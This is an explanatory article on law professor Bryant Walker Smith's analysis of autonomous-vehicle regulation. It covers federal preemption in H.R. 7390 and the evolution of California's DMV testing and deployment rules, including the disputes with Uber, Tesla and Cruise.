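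Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can specify what it is overriding and can add a "savings clause" to protect other state laws, but judges decide what the words mean. In written answers to senators, Smith used the 1966 federal vehicle safety act to show how difficult this interpretation can be. The act has a savings clause under which a manufacturer may be liable for an injury even if its car met every federal standard. In 2000 the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against a crash victim who had sued Honda over a missing airbag, because the federal standard had let automakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. In 2011 it allowed a similar claim against Mazda over a missing shoulder belt to proceed, although the standard had given automakers a choice there too.

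The preemption language in H.R. 7390 is longer. Smith asked twelve questions about it and said he could have asked more. Some were about problems similar to those in Michigan.

Smith questioned how the bill treats sales. It prohibits states from stopping a manufacturer from offering an AV for sale, but it also preserves any state law "relating to the sale" of AVs by a manufacturer. A state law banning those sales would fall under both provisions.

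Smith also asked why the bill does not explicitly mention the operation of AVs. Suppose a state refuses a ride-hailing permit to a company that builds and runs its own robotaxis. The refusal arguably prohibits a manufacturer, in part, from introducing its vehicles into commerce, which would make it illegal. A competitor that bought the same cars might have no such protection, because the clause covers only manufacturers. A company's right to run taxis could therefore depend on who built them, as in Michigan.

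The bill preserves state authority over traffic laws, which might let a state require an attentive human driver to supervise every vehicle on its roads at all times. If so, manufacturers could sell robotaxis, but nobody could use them there without a driver, and the preemption would achieve very little.

Smith questioned the savings clause on lawsuits, which provides that compliance with certain provisions "does not exempt a person from liability at common law." One of these provisions, section 30130(b)(1)(B), authorizes the Secretary of Transportation to write regulations, so only the Department of Transportation could comply with it. Smith also worried that a judge might infer from this short list that complying with an unlisted provision does protect a company from lawsuits.

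Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida had already offered a replacement text, dated February 8, that dealt with some of these problems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) names laws on dealer franchises and direct sales, which the sales exception was probably meant to cover. It also preserves state authority over vehicle operation that is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of an ADS. That exception may cover almost nothing, since operating the vehicle is what an ADS does. A rule against blocking fire trucks, for example, concerns both operation and performance. The substitute also keeps the odd reference in the savings clause. It is unclear whether the subcommittee adopted this text, and Smith's questions quoted the original.

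### National rules or state authority

In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), Smith called preemption "profoundly short-sighted." He said many states would like the federal government to lead, but Congress should make that happen by giving the Department of Transportation instructions and money, not by ordering states to stop. States can order an unsafe vehicle off the road, and their juries can hold a manufacturer responsible when federal standards are out of date. NHTSA is tiny for the duties it has. Local officials also do a lot of unpaid work for AV companies, such as waking sleeping passengers and moving stuck cars. In *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he added that local officials want to ticket AV companies for moving violations as they would any other driver. Michigan's deeming clause had left in doubt whether they could.

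His political argument for local control was that people who can restrict a technology are less likely to turn against it completely. He would advise a community not to ban AVs, but he wanted it to have the option. He expected the industry to survive "a few modern-day Mackinac Islands," a reference to the Michigan island that bans cars.

Executives from Tesla and Waymo urged the Senate to allow faster deployment, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. Others at the hearing connected preemption with competition from China. Smith replied that Congress can't preempt Chinese law, and that companies in China must negotiate with each city before running AVs without a safety driver. The second point is stronger because the argument was presumably that local rules put American companies at a disadvantage. Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving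 cars, overriding states* (2026) reported that Latta presented his House bill as a way to fill gaps in passenger and public safety. Bilirakis argued that AVs would save lives by reducing human error. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group had pushed for the measure and unions had resisted it.

Smith's criticism of Michigan is some of the better evidence for a national rule. A company that operates in twenty states may face twenty definitions of "driver," and some of them will be as bad as Michigan's. Smith answered that Congress was not drafting any better. Its mistakes would apply everywhere at once, and he doubted that Congress would be "eager to attempt a sequel." This is a good argument against H.R. 7390 as written, but a weaker one against a short, clear federal law.

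### Where the bill stands

On February 10, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send H.R. 7390 to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, the last action listed in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Debbie Dingell, its Democratic cosponsor, withdrew her support and voted no, though Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that she still expected a bipartisan law. The bill was not among the 16 that the full committee approved on May 21, according to the committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). In June, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported that the committee had not reached a bipartisan consensus but that its leaders hoped to attach the bill to a large road-funding package.

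That package, the BUILD America 250 Act, has its own rules for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles. It passed the House transportation committee by 62 votes to 2 in May, and Sidley warned in *The BUILD America 250 Act* that it could preempt some state and local regulation. Democrats won the House in November. Their likely committee chair, Rick Larsen, said they would not start from scratch on the road bill, according to Wilson (2026) in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

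Federal rules could preempt some state laws even if neither bill passes. The Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how AVs behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. If NHTSA issues these as federal safety standards, the 1966 act will generally prevent states from keeping different standards for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. H.R. 7390 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

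## How has Smith judged California's testing and deployment rules?

In 2012, California passed SB 1298, which said that state law did not prohibit automated vehicles. Smith was making a similar argument about the whole country. But the act also required the DMV to write rules for testing and deploying these vehicles, which led to a permit system. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) forbids anyone to operate a vehicle "in autonomous mode on public roads" except as the statute and the DMV's rules allow.

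Smith saw a flaw in the act's main definition, which describes "autonomous technology" as technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator." Similar wording had worked in Nevada for excluding driver aids, but California's definition, read literally, covers only vehicles that need no monitoring. Companies test vehicles because the vehicles can't yet drive reliably on their own, and the act itself requires a test driver to sit behind the wheel and monitor them.

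Smith pointed out the problem while Nevada was drafting its regulation, and again when California borrowed the language. He told the Daily Journal in 2013 that the act tried to draw a "bright line" around autonomous technology, which could be hard to do in practice. A company first exploited this in 2016.

### How safe is safe enough?

The DMV wrote the rules in two stages. The first rule, released in May 2014, covered testing by companies that kept a human driver in the car. A commenter, Robert Peterson, had objected that the rule did not say how safe a vehicle must be. The DMV answered that its rule was consistent with federal vehicle regulation, which relies on manufacturers to certify their own products.

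Smith found the exchange striking because the same reasoning could apply to the second rule, which covered ordinary consumer use and was due by the start of 2015. He also thought the DMV had made federal self-certification sound vaguer than it is. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet specific written standards, but none existed for an ADS, so a company in California could certify only its own opinion that the vehicle was safe. Smith understood why a DMV would rather leave the question to NHTSA.

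Nevada had required companies that wanted to test there to post a bond and to have already driven 10,000 miles. Smith interpreted these conditions as entry barriers that tested the company more than the vehicle, on the assumption that a developer able to meet them would also have the internal controls and incentives to be careful. Critics told California that this approach was too deferential. The 10,000 miles proved little, since by Smith's later account it takes "literally millions of miles" on real roads to establish directly that a system is safe.

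Smith suggested another approach, though he was "by no means committed to" it. Each developer would have to argue publicly that its system was safe. Anyone could challenge the argument, and independent reviewers would examine it. Regulators would then have something to judge before anyone had agreed on a definition of "safe." The proposal did not settle what regulators should do when the reviewers disagreed, and Smith listed "who decides?" among the open questions. By 2016, he had slides on the idea, titled "The Public Safety Case."

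### Good news for Texas

The DMV missed the deadline for its second rule. In December 2015 it published a draft that would have required a licensed driver in every AV, even one that never needed a human to drive, so a blind person could not have ridden alone. The legislature had not asked for that requirement. According to California DMV's *Request for Informal Feedback on Proposed Draft Regulatory Language for Autonomous Vehicles*, SB 1298 had authorized rules for vehicles "with or without a driver physically located in the driver's seat."

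Smith called California's draft rules "great news for Texas" in Stanford CIS's *California's New Self-Driving Car Rules Are Great for Texas* and said the state was "leading in the wrong direction." In Stanford CIS's *Eye on Safety, California Sets Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, he predicted a "very long slog" for established automakers as well as Google.

R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, also considered the draft too strict. Its *California DMV's proposal hits the brakes on driverless cars* objected that the draft would not let a car drop off its passengers and then park itself. The draft also required testing and certification by a third-party auditor, and R Street pointed out that no such auditors existed. The lack of auditors is also a problem for Smith's proposal, which relies on independent reviewers.

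In 2016, Smith still thought that California's effort to encourage automated driving had "complicated and in some ways impeded it," as he said in Stanford CIS's *California's proposed DMV rules for driverless cars could change*. He was specifically worried about a patchwork in which states imposed their own design requirements on production vehicles.

### Uber's sixteen cars

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in cars it called self-driving, with an employee behind the wheel. It had no testing permit. The DMV said the company needed one, but Uber refused to apply.

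In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued that the law did not cover Uber's cars. By his account, it applied to cars that could drive without human control or monitoring, which Uber's could not, and it expressly excluded driver assistance systems that need a human to control or monitor them. He said Uber's cars worked the same way as Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of people were using in the Bay Area without a permit, and that Uber had asked the DMV what the difference was and had not received an answer. He denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole and called the dispute "an important issue of principle" about treating similar technologies alike.

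In *Uber must follow California's laws* (Robohub, 2016), Smith rejected Uber's argument that its cars fell outside the state's testing rules because they still needed monitoring. He called the argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable." He reasoned that under Uber's reading, the rules would not cover any car being tested then or when the act passed, and the legislature can't have meant to write detailed rules that had no effect. Smith concluded that the legislature meant to cover "aspirationally automated driving," that is, systems whose developers intend them to drive unsupervised eventually.

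Uber's comparison with Tesla was harder to answer. Smith admitted that in both cases a human was supposed to supervise closely and the company collected data to help it automate more of the driving. But Uber called its cars self-driving and Tesla, at the time, did not. Uber also ran its cars to develop and demonstrate its technology, whereas people drove Teslas to get somewhere.

Both distinctions are sensible, but the definition includes neither. A company could avoid the first just by choosing a more modest name. The second is less useful when a company develops its system in cars it has already sold. Smith acknowledged that software updates and pilot projects would further blur the line between testing and deployment.

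Smith had criticized California's rules for unduly limiting testing, but he wrote that this was "the state's prerogative." Uber did not have to test there. He also thought Uber was hurting its own interests by refusing registration and reporting. Uber had said that testing on public roads was essential to gain public trust, and registration and reporting could help it gain that trust.

On December 19, Smith said the state's options included seeking a court order against Uber's testing and revoking the cars' registrations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* reported that the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars two days later. The DMV's director offered to help Uber get a permit, which could take as little as three days. Twenty other companies already had one, including Google and Tesla. Uber complained that permit holders had to report crashes and every time a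 driver took over, and that the reports became public. It moved its cars out of California, so no court ruled on Uber's reading of the statute.

### The 2018 rules

The rules for driverless testing and deployment took effect on April 2, 2018, more than three years late. They no longer required a licensed driver in every AV. A company could test without a driver if its vehicles met the definition of level 4 or 5. The company also had to notify local authorities in writing, but the DMV had dropped an earlier requirement to coordinate testing with them.

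The DMV also changed its own definition of a test vehicle, removing the wording that Uber had relied on. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, an "autonomous test vehicle" was now one whose technology does the driving but "requires a human test driver or a remote operator" to supervise it continuously, which describes Uber's cars exactly. For deployment, the DMV kept the old test of whether the vehicle can drive without monitoring, which makes sense for a finished product. But it could not amend the statute, so a company could still have argued that the new definition went further than the legislature had allowed.

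On safety, the rules fell well short of Smith's proposal. An applicant for deployment had to summarize its testing, including mileage, methods and collisions, but it had to give the DMV an assessment of its approach to safety only if it had already published one.

Two weeks before the rules took effect, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her, but its software reacted too late, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Wansley (2026) contrast California's approach with Arizona's, which relies mostly on companies' written statements. They suggest that regulators might have prevented the crash by asking Uber more about how it monitored its safety drivers. California did not clearly ask about this either. Its testing permit requires a company to certify that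 its safety drivers have clean records and have completed training, but a driver who meets both requirements can still be distracted by a phone.

### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Five years to the day after criticizing Uber, Smith (2021) made the same complaint about Tesla in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*. Tesla was letting selected customers use a "beta" version of a system it called Full Self-Driving (FSD), and it told the DMV that the system was a level 2 driver assistance feature.

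Smith partly agreed. He distinguished a system's functional level, meaning what the developer thinks it can do now, from its aspirational level, meaning what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD was functionally driver assistance because an attentive human had to supervise it, but the name "Full Self-Driving" expressed Tesla's aspiration. Tesla warned its testers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel, a role close to the one California's statute gives a test driver. The statute also lets a manufacturer designate non-employees as test drivers, so Tesla's customers could qualify.

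He also offered a reading of the statute that would close the loophole, under which a system in development may already have the "capability" to drive without monitoring and lack only the capability to do so safely. He compared it, imperfectly as he said, to children who can drive a car but perhaps not safely. This reading is ingenious, but it is weaker than his argument from the statute's purpose because it stretches the word "capability". A system that will crash without help is capable of driving only in a weak sense, and some ordinary driver assistance might qualify too.

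Smith praised the DMV in the same post, writing that it had "performed admirably" over the previous decade in carrying out the legislature's instructions. This was much warmer than his comments from 2015 and 2016, though by then the DMV had dropped the part of the draft he most disliked.

The DMV soon began to reconsider its position, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). If it decided the cars were autonomous, Tesla would have to disclose every crash on public roads. In October 2022 Tesla demonstrated FSD to state officials and three outside consultants, including Smith. Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims* reported that Tesla had tried to keep the consultants out, questioning whether the DMV should use people who had made "negative public statements about Tesla."

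About 160,000 drivers in North America had access to the beta by then. If Smith was right, Tesla would have had to vouch for the driving record and training of each one who used it in California. That might have been good for safety, but it would probably have ended the program in the state.

The California DMV's case against Tesla concerned the company's advertising. The California Office of Administrative Hearings heard it on July 21–25, 2025, as case numbers 21-02188 and 21-02189. Smith was an expert witness for the DMV, according to Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's self-driving Tesla lies are finally catching up to him*. His article from that August, Smith (2025), *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, argues that regulators and developers, including Tesla, broadly agree that the term correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention.

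Tesla replied that it told drivers to supervise the car and that "self-driving" was "aspirational," according to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*. Smith had used the same word against the company in 2021. A company's aspiration to build a self-driving car can be a good reason to apply the testing rules, even if "self-driving" is a bad description of what the customer is buying.

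The judge found the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California DMV announced that it accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "autopilot" before the dealer suspension would apply. Tesla had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)." The DMV also said that the cars "cannot now, operate as autonomous vehicles," which is hard to reconcile with Smith's theory that they had the capability all along.

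### Cruise and the missing reports

*Regulating Robotaxis* is Smith's fullest published judgment of California's system. A footnote discloses that he formally consults for the state.

Smith and Wansley see value in the testing reports. Companies must disclose their mileage and crashes, so the DMV can calculate a rough crash rate. California also publishes the companies' accounts of their crashes, which NHTSA lets them redact in its own reports. But under the rules in force when they wrote, a company could stop reporting a vehicle's miles and crashes to the state once the vehicle operated under a deployment permit. They call this "unfortunate." It meant the public learned less about a company just as it began to carry more passengers.

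Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had obtained all three of California's permits, for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. In the summer of 2023 one of its cars collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, and the DMV made it halve its fleet. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told regulators about the first collision but not the dragging. When the DMV learned about the dragging, it suspended Cruise's permits because it considered the vehicles unsafe and because the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors closed the robotaxi business the next year.

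California's permit requirements did not keep Cruise, an untrustworthy company, off the road, but the state later removed it by suspending its permits. Smith has since put more emphasis on the companies themselves, telling senators in 2026 that their trustworthiness is the best available proxy for a system's safety. He cited Cruise's partial account of the crash as an example of what to look for.

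### Tickets, safety cases and the 2026 rules

California police also had no clear way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. Daily Journal's *No box for robot* explains that an officer can leave a parking ticket on a windshield but can cite a moving violation only by accusing somebody of it. AB 1777, enacted in 2024 and effective in July 2026, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which then has 72 hours to report it to the DMV.

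This goes part of the way toward Smith's goal of treating the company as the driver. Arizona's statute goes further by allowing the company to receive an ordinary traffic citation. San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the DMV to specify how the notices would lead to penalties, and suggested a points system like the one for human drivers.

That request was part of SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), a long critique that found the rules the DMV proposed in April 2025 too weak. SFCTA objected that the draft let the DMV act against vehicles that posed an "unreasonable risk" but set no measure of risk. Peterson had made much the same complaint in 2014. SFCTA suggested comparing an AV with an attentive, unimpaired human driver in the same conditions.

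SFCTA also criticized the mileage requirement. The draft required 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before a company could test without one, and another 50,000 before deployment. SFCTA calculated that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days, so a company could go from its first test to full deployment in under two months. It wanted at least a million miles at each stage. Even that would not prove that a system was safe, since Cruise had tested for millions of miles before the dragging.

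The DMV revised the proposal in December 2025 and again in January 2026. The January version, California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), finally addressed Uber's argument directly. It provided that having an employee, contractor or designee in the car to monitor it does not affect whether the car is an autonomous test vehicle. It also let the DMV consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage when deciding what a system is.

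The final rules came on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main changes:

- The 50,000-mile requirement stayed for light vehicles. Heavy trucks, which the state had previously banned from automated operation, need 500,000 miles at each stage.
- Companies must report more about crashes, along with miles traveled, system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. This appears to fill the gap that Smith and Wansley had criticized.
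- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or operation in bad weather without suspending its permit.
- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency area, direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes.
- Applicants must prepare a safety case covering their hardware, software and operations.

The safety case resembles what Smith had tentatively proposed twelve years earlier, but he wanted the argument to be public and open to independent review. SFCTA asked for a similar review by outside experts, whom the DMV would choose and the manufacturer would pay. It doubted that the DMV had enough staff to check documents that can run to hundreds of pages. The DMV did not announce any such review.

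A power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 suggests why outside review might help. When traffic signals went dark, Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because they sent more requests for help than its remote staff could handle. Smith told senators that a federal advisory committee had warned of this problem a year earlier. Waymo had planned for single broken signals but not for a wider failure. Smith thinks a good safety case must plan realistically for much larger disasters, and that the company must keep updating it as long as its vehicles are on the road.

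### California and Texas

Smith's 2015 joke about Texas proved most accurate for trucks. California companies had to test their heavy trucks in states such as Texas because California gave them no legal way to do it, according to the trade site Carrier Atlas. The prediction looks less accurate for robotaxis, since Waymo carries passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles as well as in Austin. However, robotaxi companies in California must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new DMV rules do not change, according to Inside Global Tech.

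Texas has moved a little closer to California. In 2025 it passed SB 2807, which requires companies to get authorization from the Texas DMV before running AVs commercially without a human driver. Companies still mostly certify their own vehicles and do not have to go through California's three permits. But the agency can restrict or withdraw an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public, a power much like the one California used against Cruise.

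Smith no longer describes the states as being in a race that California is losing. In his 2026 testimony, he said that some companies had chosen California for "the certainty they believe it offers" and others had chosen Texas for its flexibility, while Waymo had chosen both. He counted having that choice among the benefits of leaving the rules to the states.
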